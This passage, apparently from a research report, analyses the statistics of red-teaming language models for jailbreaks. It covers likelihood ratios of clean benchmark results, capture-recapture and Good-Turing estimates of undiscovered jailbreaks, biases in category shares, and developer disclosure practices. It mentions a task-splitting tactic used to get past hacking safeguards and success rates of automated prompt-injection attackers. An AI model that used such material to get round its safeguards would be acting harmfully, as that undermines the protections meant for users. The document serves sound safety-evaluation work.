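The bound also doesn't apply to inputs unlike those in the test. A model could fail mainly on a kind of request that users send very often but the test almost never includes. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Those messages came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

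### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result, with no harmful replies, favours one hypothesis over another. Under the first hypothesis, the model replies harmfully to a fraction p of the test prompts. Under the second, the fraction is half as large, which is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

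[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio of 0.1 shifts the odds tenfold towards the lower rate.

| Higher harm rate p | Chance of a clean result in 520 prompts at that rate | Likelihood ratio of the clean result | Prompts needed for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.97 | 46,049 |
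| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 460,514 |

If someone considered the two hypotheses equally likely before the test, then after a clean result they would give the higher rate a 7% chance in the first row, a 44% chance in the second, and close to 50% in the last two. A clean result on the same 520 prompts can therefore be strong evidence about a common harm but almost no evidence about a rare one.

The shift needed depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a hundredfold shift. That takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. For harms too rare to test within a realistic budget, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger benchmarks.

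Kaur writes that at a 1% harm rate a clean result outweighs a single observed failure. The clean result is stronger evidence, but both favour a lower rate. We would expect about five harmful replies in 520 if the rate were 1% and between two and three if it were 0.5%, so even one harmful reply favours the lower rate. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the model is capable of the behaviour, which a clean result can't rule out.

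A tester can learn more from failed attempts by measuring how close they came to succeeding. Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on the probability of a harmful reply to each query, so they can use a set of queries that all failed. A contractor who sees only refusals doesn't have those probabilities.

### Why an adaptive campaign counts once

The prompt counts in the table don't apply to an expert who chooses each attempt after reading the reply to the last one. If the expert settles on an approach that the model resists, the next fifty attempts will probably fail for the same reason. Kaur therefore counts a campaign as one trial, however many attempts it contains. A second trial must start without information from the first and use a different person or, for an automated search, a different random seed.

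If we wrongly treated 1,000 adaptive attempts as independent, the exact formula would put the success rate per attempt below 0.3%. Counting them as one campaign makes n equal to 1, and the upper bound on the success rate per campaign is then 95%. If five independent campaigns all fail, the bound falls to 45%.

A single campaign can still be good evidence if it separates safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose it would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails to break a model, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus safe is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, about the same as for a clean result on 4,400 fixed prompts at the 0.1% harm rate. If the campaign would instead break 85% of the safe models, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, or 0.67, and its failure is weak evidence of safety. Readers can't tell from a high attack success rate which kind of campaign was run.

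To estimate the 90%, Kaur asks for a positive control, a reference model that testers know to be capable of the harmful behaviour. If a red team can't get malicious code out of a model that is known to write it, the team's failure against the bank's assistant is weak evidence that the assistant is safe. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. Even a good control may make the test look more sensitive than it is, because the real target might detect that it is being evaluated and behave better than usual. The 10% is even harder to estimate, because that requires a model already known to be acceptably safe.

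### Two teams and their overlap

When a search does find something, a second search can help estimate how much both missed. Biologists catch some animals, tag and release them, and later catch a second sample. If half of the second sample has tags, the first catch probably took about half of the population. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains this capture-recapture method and notes that people have also used it to estimate the number of software faults.

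Suppose two red teams independently test the same model in two harm categories. The first team finds n₁ jailbreaks and the second finds n₂, including m that both find.

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Found by team 1 (n₁) | 30 | 10 |
| Found by team 2 (n₂) | 24 | 8 |
| Found by both (m) | 12 | 1 |
| Different jailbreaks found | 42 | 17 |
| Estimated total | 59 | 49 |
| 95% interval for the total | 47 to 94 | 22 to about 3,200 |

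In category A, team 1 found 12 of team 2's 24 jailbreaks, so its detection probability is about 50%. In category B, it found one of team 2's eight, or 12.5%. The overlap between the teams gives the detection probabilities that reweighting requires and red teams usually lack. Dividing team 1's findings by these probabilities gives estimated totals of 30/0.5 = 60 jailbreaks in A and 10/0.125 = 80 in B.

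With so few jailbreaks in common, 80 is unreliable, and with none in common the division would be impossible. Chapman's estimator corrects for small counts:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

This gives 31 × 25 / 13 − 1 = 58.6 for A and 11 × 9 / 2 − 1 = 48.5 for B. The teams missed an estimated 17 jailbreaks in A and 32 in B. Category A has 71% of the findings but only 55% of the estimated total.

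The usual standard error is the square root of

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

which is 8 for A and 23 for B. Adding and subtracting about two standard errors would put B's total between 4 and 93, although the teams have already found 17. The intervals in the table avoid this problem. They contain every total for which an overlap as small as the observed one, and an overlap as large, would each occur at least 2.5% of the time. B's interval is enormous because it depends on a single shared jailbreak. With none in common the estimate would have been 98, and with two it would have been 32. If all we know is that both totals lie within their intervals, B's share of the jailbreaks could be anywhere from 19% to 99%.

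### Shared tricks and other causes of false overlap

The intervals still assume that team 2 was no more likely to find a jailbreak if team 1 had found it. This assumption fails when testers read the same forums and try the same tricks. Their lists then overlap more than independent lists would, so the teams appear to have found a larger share of the existing jailbreaks than they did, and the estimate is too low. If the teams in category A had shared 8 jailbreaks instead of 12, the estimate would have been 85 instead of 59.

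This can happen even if the teams don't communicate. Suppose a category has 100 jailbreaks, and 50 of them use well-known tricks. Each team finds half of those and a tenth of the rest, which makes 30 jailbreaks per team. On average, the two teams have 13 in common, and Chapman's formula gives an estimate of about 68. If each team had the same 30% chance of finding every jailbreak, they would have 9 in common on average, and the estimate would be about 95.

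Other mistakes push the estimate up. If organisers give each team different subjects to test, the overlap shrinks and the estimate grows. The same happens when nobody notices that two differently worded entries are the same jailbreak. Entries that aren't jailbreaks also inflate the total. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives the exact error when one list is complete and correct. If that list has 60 jailbreaks and the other team reports 20 items, of which 15 are genuine, the simple estimate is 60 × 20 / 15 = 80, although the true total is 60.

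The paper traces the use of capture-recapture in software inspection to Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects each inspector found as one capture. They applied the method to 13 review sessions but couldn't check the estimates, because nobody knew the true number of defects. Red teams would have the same difficulty. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) points out that the method always requires some assumption about the cases that no search captured.

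In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used incomplete logs to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken, then checked the estimates against a separate record of the true count. In one experiment, two components that forwarded log entries were shut down together and restarted. An estimate that also used a record of the system's final state had a 95% interval that contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. With only the two logs that had failed together, the interval contained the true count in 10 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their records.

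Another test simulated losses that were a fifth more common for actions the final record couldn't show. The 95% intervals then contained the true count only 19% of the time but were barely wider than before, so an auditor would have had no warning. For a red team, the equivalent of the final record would be a list from a very different source, such as user reports of problems. A second team of similar contractors would be more like the second log.

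One way to allow for dependence is to limit its strength, as *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) does. Write θ for the odds that team 2 finds a jailbreak if team 1 found it, divided by the odds if team 1 missed it. Independence means that θ is 1. The number that both teams missed is then

θ × (found only by team 1) × (found only by team 2) / (found by both)

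In category A this is θ × 18 × 12 / 12 = 18θ, and in B it is θ × 9 × 7 / 1 = 63θ. If θ is between 1/3 and 3, A has between 48 and 96 jailbreaks in total and B has between 38 and 206. These ranges don't account for chance variation.

Theodoro lists two other applications to language models, one to the completeness of a security audit and one to mistakes in data labels. In the second, the intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a raw count. No published study appears to have used the method to compare how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered in different harm categories.

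### The probability of finding something new

Another estimate needs only one search, provided that somebody records how often each kind of jailbreak turned up. Write f₁ for the number of kinds that appeared exactly once in n attempts. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next attempt will reveal a new kind is

f₁ / n

If we remove one attempt from the record, its result is new compared with the others only if its kind appeared exactly once. Repeating this for all n attempts gives f₁ new results, where f₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once. We therefore estimate the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind as f₁/n. For instance, if 15 kinds of fraud jailbreak appeared exactly once in 1,000 attempts, the estimate is 1.5%.

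Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German naval codes, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Böhme treats the inputs as animals caught in a forest and the paths they take through the code as species. In one example, a fuzzer sent 63.6 million inputs to an image-processing program in 12 hours. It found 4,944 paths, 447 of which it had seen only once, and no crashes. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 447 / 63.6 million, or 7 in a million. By 24 hours, that chance was below one in a million.

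Since a crash would count as a new species, this probability is also an upper estimate of the chance that the next input causes a first crash. The method is informative even when there are no crashes because it counts paths. A red team that counted only kinds of jailbreak would have f₁ = 0 in a category with no findings, and the estimate would be zero again. It would need to classify the model's replies more finely, including harmless ones, so that any jailbreak would fall into a new class.

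Böhme also estimates the total number of species by adding f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already seen, where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. After 12 hours f₂ was 70, so the estimate was 4,944 + 447²/140, or about 6,370 paths. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimate had fallen to 5,408, so the first estimate was probably almost 20% too high.

These figures cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate. A red team's estimate would likewise cover only what its testers might try, and real attackers may try other things. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to problems that users encounter, to estimate the chance that the next user meets a new one. The formula requires a record of every encounter, so it fails on a list with one entry per defect, and most red-team reports resemble such a list. After the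 bank's staff removed duplicates, each of their 100 findings appeared once, so f₁/n computed from the report would be 100%.

Despite the title, f₁/n is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, it averaged 29.3%, slightly above the true 27.7%, but it was too low in 47% of samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution if the samples are independent. With 1,000 attempts and 95% confidence, it allows an error of 16 percentage points, so it is of little use for rare jailbreaks.

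Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied a refined version to language models, though not to jailbreaks. They asked each model for mathematical theorems thousands of times, removed invented ones, merged different names for the same theorem and estimated how many more would appear in 100 times as many answers. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 versus 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 versus 1,189). A red team could do the same by using judges to reject failed attempts and merging jailbreaks that rely on the same trick. However, the researchers used the same prompt every time, whereas red teamers change their approach as they learn.

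*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots the probability that a search has found a jailbreak after each additional strategy. The curve shows how quickly an agent's defences fail but doesn't estimate how many jailbreaks remain.

### Searches that learn as they go

The Good-Turing estimate can be far too low when a tester changes methods. Suppose a tester makes 900 attempts with a method that never works, then switches to one that reveals a new kind of jailbreak in 5% of attempts. After 100 attempts with the new method, the tester should have found about five kinds, each seen once. The estimate is 5/1,000 = 0.5%, but the chance that the next attempt with the new method reveals a new kind is 5%.

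Many fuzzers learn in a similar way, by keeping inputs that reached new code and modifying them further. Böhme tested the estimates with such a fuzzer on six programs and found the estimation errors reasonably small. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) report in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk, because the chance of finding a particular software error rises during the search. They call this problem adaptive bias. An engineer who relied on these estimators might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

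The estimate can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth test reaches a long stretch of new code. The number of code blocks seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and f₁/n becomes 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the tests that contain at least one such block, which gives 3/100. In experiments with real programs, the median error of this method was a fifth of the ordinary estimate's. A universal jailbreak could cause the same problem in red teaming, since one discovery may unlock dozens of forbidden requests. Counting the attempts that led to something new, rather than the requests they unlocked, would avoid it.

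### Frequent faults come first

Even a search with a fixed method doesn't find faults in a representative order. Adams described this for software in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* in 1984, using a model in which each defect causes problems at its own rate. Most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from fixing a few high-rate defects, which users ran into early in the software's life.

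The order of discovery can change category shares. In an invented example, every attempt in categories X and Y has a 10% chance of success, but the successes come from 10 jailbreaks in X and 1,000 in Y.

| | Category X | Category Y |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance of hitting each one per attempt | 1% | 0.01% |
| Expected number found after 100 attempts | 6 | 10 |
| Expected number found after 10,000 attempts | 10 | 632 |
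| Chance that the next attempt finds a new one | almost 0% | 3.7% |

If the red team stops after 100 attempts in each category, X accounts for about 39% of the findings. After 10,000 attempts in each, it accounts for less than 2%, although the model and the split of effort are the same. The difference between X and Y doesn't show in their success rates, but it would show in Good-Turing estimates, which use the number of kinds seen exactly once. After 10,000 attempts, that number would be close to zero in X and about 368 in Y.

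Adams's result is reassuring for ordinary use, since the faults that remain after early repairs tend to be ones that few people encounter. It is less reassuring about deliberate misuse, because an attacker can search for a rare jailbreak and then use it repeatedly.

### Bounds when detection is uncertain

Organisers who can't estimate detection probabilities may still be able to limit them to a range. Write f for a category's finding share and γ for the highest plausible detection probability divided by the lowest. If every jailbreak's detection probability lies within the range, the category's jailbreak share is between

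f / (f + γ(1 − f)) and γf / (γf + 1 − f)

The lower limit assumes that the category's jailbreaks were as easy to find as possible and all others as hard as possible, and the upper limit assumes the reverse. In the example with 120 weapons findings and 40 fraud findings, f is 75%. If detection probabilities could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, γ is 3 and the weapons share is between 50% and 90%. The true share of 20% falls outside these bounds because the true detection probabilities were 60% for weapons and 5% for fraud. A range from 5% to 60% gives γ = 12 and bounds of 20% and 97%.

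These limits are a special case of a method by Aronow and Lee, which *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) describes and refines. The paper estimates the average mathematics score that Chile's Aymara students would have had if all of them had taken the university admission test. The 847 who took it averaged 502. If some students were up to nine times as likely as others to take it, the average for all of them was between 410 and 591. Also assuming that the scores were symmetrically distributed narrowed the range to between 426 and 578. Harm categories have no natural order, so a red team can't narrow its limits by assuming symmetry.

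*An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) tightens intervals like these with facts about the whole population, such as survey response rates. A red team might instead know which category was easier to search. After 12,000 weapons attempts and 400 fraud attempts, it could argue that it was at least as likely to find any given weapons jailbreak as any given fraud one. Weapons jailbreaks' share of all jailbreaks then can't exceed their 75% share of the findings, so the bounds become 20% and 75%. This argument relies on judgment, because more attempts don't guarantee a higher detection probability.

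The bounds don't account for sampling error, which matters most for small categories. For a category with no findings, f is zero, so both bounds are zero whatever γ is. In that case, the calculation at the start of this section is more useful.

Comparing two categories may require less information than estimating either one's share. In the Singapore challenge, gender had 348 findings and the open category of unique challenges had 127. If all the findings were genuine, the models had more gender jailbreaks than open-category ones unless testers were over 2.7 times as likely to find a given gender jailbreak as a given open-category one. "Race, religion and ethnicity" had 305 findings, so the order of that category and gender would reverse if testers were 15% more likely to find a given gender jailbreak.

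## When category shares can be used, and what a report must disclose

Most readers of a red-team report have no detection probabilities and no second team to compare with. They have a column of percentages, and it is tempting to treat the largest as the largest risk. There is a serious argument for doing so:

1. Skilled testers try what attackers would try.
2. They search every harm category equally hard.
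3. Judges recognise success equally well in every category.
4. Organisers count findings the same way in every category.

Therefore, each category's share of the findings approximates its share of the risk. The premises only have to be roughly true, so pointing out that testers aren't criminals doesn't refute the argument.

### Testers and attackers

Testers and attackers read the same forums and use the same tools, and a trick that works for one group usually works for the other. Organisers can also imitate attackers deliberately. Gray Swan trains Shade, its automated attacker, partly on techniques that people used in its contests. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's first open-weight model, the aim is to apply as much pressure as a skilled real attacker could.

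This is a good defence of the claim that testers use attackers' methods, but the premise also requires testers to share attackers' goals. An attacker who wants ransomware won't settle for a sexist joke, but a tester who has to spend an hour looking for jailbreaks might. Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with little time kept returning to the same risk area because it was easy to get harmful output there. They warn that harder areas may go completely untested.

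Organisers who knew how common each goal is among attackers could respond by assigning goals to testers in the same proportions. But the testers would then no longer divide their effort equally. In the earlier example where 90% of attackers' goals concern fraud, fraud accounts for 69% of the successes if testers copy the attackers and 20% if they split their attempts evenly. The argument is consistent only if "equally hard" means with equal skill and persistence per attempt, while the number of attempts follows the attackers' interests.

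### Equal search

An organiser can at least enforce equal numbers of attempts. Reflection's own safety test uses 100 conversations for each of 15 harm categories, and Shade makes up to 200 attempts at each scenario.

The number of scenarios then determines much of the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists 50 scenarios for biological weapons, 50 for chemical weapons, 100 for hacking, 50 for other harmful content and 85 for planted instructions. If Shade broke all of them, hacking would account for 30% of the broken scenarios and biological weapons for 15%, regardless of which model was tested. A category's share of findings matches its share of jailbreaks only if jailbreaks in every category are equally likely to be detected, and even equal numbers of scenarios and attempts wouldn't ensure that.

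Reporting the fraction of scenarios broken in each category is a sensible way to avoid the problem of unequal scenario counts, but it replaces the shares with success rates.

### Equal judging

Developers check their automated judges. For Beam, three people labelled each of 600 replies, and the judge agreed with the majority label 91.5% of the time. Agreement could still differ between categories. If the 600 replies were spread evenly over 15 categories, each category would have 40, and its agreement rate would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

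The standard of success can also differ between categories. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes long test conversations that a grader scores against a separate rubric for each risk area, and it warns against comparing scores across categories. In a separate test of single requests, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. Many of the replies marked as failures discouraged drug use but included practical detail, which Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted against them.

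If the organisers know the judge's error rates in each category, they can correct for them. Solving the earlier formula for the true success rate gives

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where TPR is the fraction of real successes that the judge accepts and FPR the fraction of failures. With a measured rate of 5.85%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the true rate is 1%. If the FPR is really 5.5%, the true rate is only 0.4%. For rare successes, the correction therefore requires a very precise estimate of the judge's errors.

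### Equal counting

Organisers can apply one rule for duplicates and one definition of a finding throughout. This premise is the easiest to satisfy, though it takes more than good intentions. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them:

- One consisted of finding and repairing a flaw, which the rules allow.
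- In the other ten, testers had split a task into requests that were each permitted.
- Six of those ten produced no working attack.
- The remaining four produced one only with help from a second, weaker model.

A report could reasonably count 11, 10, 4 or 0 findings here. If one team counts candidate breaks in fraud and another counts only complete attacks in hacking, their combined shares mean very little. Publishing the count at each stage would let readers apply the same counting rule to both teams' findings.

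### Small errors in every premise

Suppose each of the four premises is off by enough to distort the ratio between two categories by a factor of 1.5. If all four errors point the same way, the combined distortion is a factor of about 5, and two equally common categories appear as 83% and 17%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical distortion is a factor of about 2.25, or 69% against 31%. Roughly true premises are therefore good enough only when the differences between the shares are large.

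Even if the four premises were exactly true, they would give only each category's share of successful attacks. Inferring risk from that share requires a fifth premise, that a successful attack does about the same harm in every category. Few people would defend that premise for a list that includes both rude jokes and nerve agents.

### Would a larger contest help?

More findings reduce sampling error. Suppose half of a model's jailbreaks concern fraud, but fraud jailbreaks are 1.5 times as likely to be found as others, so the expected finding share is 60%. The usual 95% interval for a share then behaves as follows:

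| Findings | Typical interval around 60% | Chance that the interval contains the true 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±19 points | 85% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 46% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | almost 0% |

The error is ten points in every row. A small contest's margin of error is wide enough to include the right answer most of the time, but as the contest grows, the margin shrinks around an estimate of the wrong quantity. A larger contest reduces selection bias only if it changes who searches or what they try, or if it finds nearly all the jailbreaks.

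With strong models, even a large contest may also produce too few findings for category shares to be informative. SC Media reports that a public bounty on Claude Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced two jailbreaks, both limited to particular tasks. With two findings, a category's share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Shade's test of Fable 5.1 had a similar result. Shade tried 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, which have both legitimate and harmful purposes, and got useful information on two, both dual-use. A report could truthfully say that dual-use questions made up 100% of the successes, but two successes placed at random among the 200 questions would both be dual-use about a quarter of the time.

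### What the findings support without correction

One genuine finding is enough to show that a fault exists. Kaur expresses the strength of this evidence as 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure reports a reproducible failure in a model that is incapable of it. If ε is 1%, the finding multiplies by 100 the odds that the model is capable of the failure. The category's share doesn't enter the calculation, so a malicious-code finding is equally strong evidence whether it is the only one or one of fifty.

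Category shares also have a modest use when the findings serve as a repair list. If half of the findings concern fraud, the fraud team has half of the list to work through. But the shares change as teams make repairs. Suppose the bank from the first section repairs its 50 fraud findings and leaves the 30 for gender bias and 20 for malicious code. Malicious code rises from 20% to 40% of the remaining findings, although the assistant produces it as readily as before. Reflection trained Beam on failures from earlier rounds of red teaming, so a tally of all the rounds would include faults that the released model may no longer have.

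The shares are a less reliable record of where testers looked. They worked well for the Singapore challenge, where success rates per submission were nearly equal, but at the bank, malicious code received 10% of the attempts and produced 20% of the findings. A category with no findings could have resisted a thousand attempts or never been tried. The number of attempts in each category shows directly where testers looked.

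### Comparing models under one protocol

If the same search runs against two models, some of its biases cancel. The finding odds of two categories equal their jailbreak odds times the ratio of their detection probabilities. If that ratio is the same for both models, dividing one model's odds by the other's removes it:

finding odds in model 1 / finding odds in model 2 = jailbreak odds in model 1 / jailbreak odds in model 2

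For example, suppose a search finds 120 weapons and 40 fraud jailbreaks in an old model, then 60 of each in its successor. The odds of weapons to fraud among findings fall from 3:1 to 1:1. The odds among all jailbreaks also fall to a third of their former value, though that value is unknown. This conclusion about all jailbreaks fails if the developer trained the new model on the search's earlier weapons findings, because the search would then be worse at finding any weapons jailbreaks that remain.

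Success rates on a fixed test are a simpler basis for comparison. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tests three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories with four families of automated attack. The same five judge models check every apparent success, and at least four must agree. Differences in success rates between the models therefore can't come from different requests or judges.

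They can still depend on the attacker. Anthropic reports two tests in which versions of Shade made 200 attempts at each of the same 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. These are success rates per attempt, with the models' reasoning switched on and Anthropic's extra detectors for planted instructions switched off:

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
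|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |

Fable 5.1 looks more vulnerable than Opus 5 to the earlier attacker and less vulnerable to the stronger one. Each comparison is fair for its own attacker. In the earlier test, a safety filter rerouted about 95% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the 9.26% figure mostly measures Opus 4.8.

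A shared set of attacks gives a biased comparison if people wrote the attacks against only some of the models. Anthropic notes that models targeted in Gray Swan's contests usually do worse on benchmarks built from those contests, because the attacks fit those models. Anthropic therefore reports Gray Swan benchmark scores only for models that were not targets.

Comparisons also need a lot of data. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 22.6%. Making the same comparison separately in 15 categories would take about 55,000 prompts per model.

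### What should a developer repair first?

A developer with a week to fix jailbreaks can't wait for a perfect risk estimate. The best reason to prioritize categories by their share of discovered jailbreaks is that attackers who work like the testers will probably find the same jailbreaks first. Fixing the categories with the most findings then removes the jailbreaks a new attacker would be most likely to find, and no other ranking takes so little work to produce.

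The advice is sound if repairs cost about the same per finding and prevent about the same harm. Otherwise it can go badly wrong. In this invented case, the developer has five days, and partial repairs prevent a proportional part of the harm:

| Category | Findings | Days to repair | Harm prevented | Harm prevented per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 50 | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| Gender bias | 30 | 3 | 30 | 10 |
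| Malicious code | 20 | 4 | 200 | 50 |

A developer who follows the shares spends all five days on fraud and prevents 100 units of harm. Spending four days on malicious code and one on fraud prevents 220. The developer won't know the harm figures precisely, but they only need to be accurate enough to rank malicious code first. In this example, malicious code would still come first if repairing it prevented 100 units instead of 200.

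Anthropic rates the severity of a jailbreak on four scales: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The number of findings in a category has some bearing on how easily an attacker could obtain a jailbreak, but almost none on the other three scales. A developer could sort the repair list by severity, then by how much work each repair takes, and use the number of similar findings to break ties.

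In the next round of testing, sending testers back to the categories with the largest shares would recreate the feedback loop seen in predictive policing.

### What reporting templates ask for

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive statements about the attacks in a test from inferential claims about attacks in general and evaluative claims that one system is safer than another. "Fraud made up 50 of our 100 findings" is descriptive and needs no further support. For success rates to count as evidence that one system is safer, they ask for conceptual coherence (the underlying quantities are worth comparing) and measurement validity (the reported rates measure those quantities). A precise definition isn't enough, because one could define unsafe output as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly without learning anything about safety.

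A report must state its threat model and how it combines the results of repeated attempts, so that readers can tell whether two percentages measure the same thing.

Kaur's template is more detailed. It has 22 fields, which a developer would fill in for every harm category and every model before citing a clean result as evidence of safety. They include:

- the trial unit, with a reminder that an adaptive campaign counts once
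- the exact numbers of trials and harmful results, in the same unit
- the number of replies per prompt and how strongly results from similar prompts are correlated
- the red team's success rate against a model known to be capable of the harm
- the strongest claim that the numbers support.

Kaur says developers already have the data for nearly all of this when they test. In a preliminary review of nine public developer documents, Kaur found exact counts of both harmful results and trials for only one measured outcome. None of the nine included the correlations needed to interpret the result.

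One of the nine, the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, shows why the trial unit matters. It reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses per prompt, for a total of 1,640, and the card doesn't report how many of those were harmful. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, the rate per response could be from 4 to 20 in 1,640, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Users would want to know the rate per response, because they receive individual responses.

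Kaur designed the template for clean results, and it has no field for prizes, duplicates or withheld findings. The question bank that Feffer and colleagues propose would fill some of these gaps. It includes questions about who was on the team, what incentives they had, how much time, computation and money the exercise used, whether the testers' resources resembled a real adversary's, and why any details are missing from the report. It has no questions about how these figures break down by category, so an organiser could answer every question and still leave the shares impossible to interpret.

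### What developers disclosed in late 2026

For its fixed tests, the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the number of conversations per category, the scoring rule and a rate for each category. For example, Beam refused or redirected 83.3% of harmful requests about biological weapons and 96.0% of those for adult sexual content.

It discloses much less about human red teaming. Testers from two contractors spent 1,500 hours on 13 categories, but the report doesn't give the hours per category or the number of findings. Even some of the numbers for Shade are hard to reconcile. The report says Gray Swan tested 50 biological scenarios, each with one subject area, but its counts by subject add up to 150. The chemical counts also add up to 150 instead of 50. The tests may have drawn on a larger pool, but a reader who wanted to turn a rate into a count would have to guess which total to use.

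Anthropic's September card gives the hours, requests and reviewed outcome of Trajectory Labs' testing, an unusually complete disclosure. The testing covered only hacking, so it produces no shares across harm categories. For planted instructions, the card reports both the fraction of attempts that succeeded and the fraction of scenarios broken at least once, which can differ widely. Against Fable 5.1, the earlier version of Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts but broke 31 of the 40 coding scenarios.

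In the same month, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model was "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview gives no jailbreak counts and refers readers to a longer system card. Elsewhere, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a valid comparison of the two models and more informative than a share would be, but it doesn't show whether hacking is a weaker area for Astra than fraud.

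### Time to first jailbreak

An organiser could instead report how long testers took to find the first jailbreak in each category. Unlike fraud's share, the time for fraud doesn't change when testers find more weapons jailbreaks or submit rewordings after the first success. This measure is also suited to assessing the risk from the many attackers who need only one jailbreak.

The average number of attempts needed for a first success doesn't show how many jailbreaks exist. In the earlier example, category X contains 10 jailbreaks and category Y contains 1,000, but every attempt in either category has a 10% chance of success, so the first success takes ten attempts on average in both.

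An estimate of the average time to a jailbreak has to include the teams that fail. Suppose five teams attack a category, three succeed after 4, 6 and 10 hours, and two give up after 20 hours each. Averaging only the successful teams gives 6.7 hours. If the chance of success per hour is constant, the better estimate is the total time spent by all five teams divided by the number of successes, or 60/3 = 20 hours.

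A single team's time is nearly useless for estimating the true average. Under the same assumption, one success after 10 hours is compatible with a true average from 2.7 to 395 hours, at 95% confidence. If ten teams all succeed, after an average of 10 hours, the range narrows to 6 to 21 hours.

A search that finds no attack gives a lower limit on the average time needed to find one, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Trajectory Labs got no working attack from Fable 5.1 alone in 74 hours, so the average could be as short as 74/3, or about 25 hours. The public bounty ran for 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, which gives a limit of about 330 hours. Both figures treat all testers' hours as equal and ignore learning, so they are better for comparing similar teams than for predicting how long a determined expert would need.

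### A minimum table

A report that gives category shares should include enough information to show how those shares arose. The table below gives this information for the bank. The hours, the checks on judging and some of the submissions are new invented figures, and the rest are unchanged.

| | Fraud | Gender bias | Malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester hours | 110 | 60 | 30 |
| Attempts | 600 | 300 | 100 |
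| Submissions | 130 | 75 | 45 |
| Accepted by the judges | 60 | 45 | 35 |
| Wrong acceptances in a re-judged sample | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Wrong rejections in a re-judged sample | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| Jailbreaks in a sample of dropped attempts | 1 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Duplicates removed | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Findings withheld | 0 | 0 | 10 |
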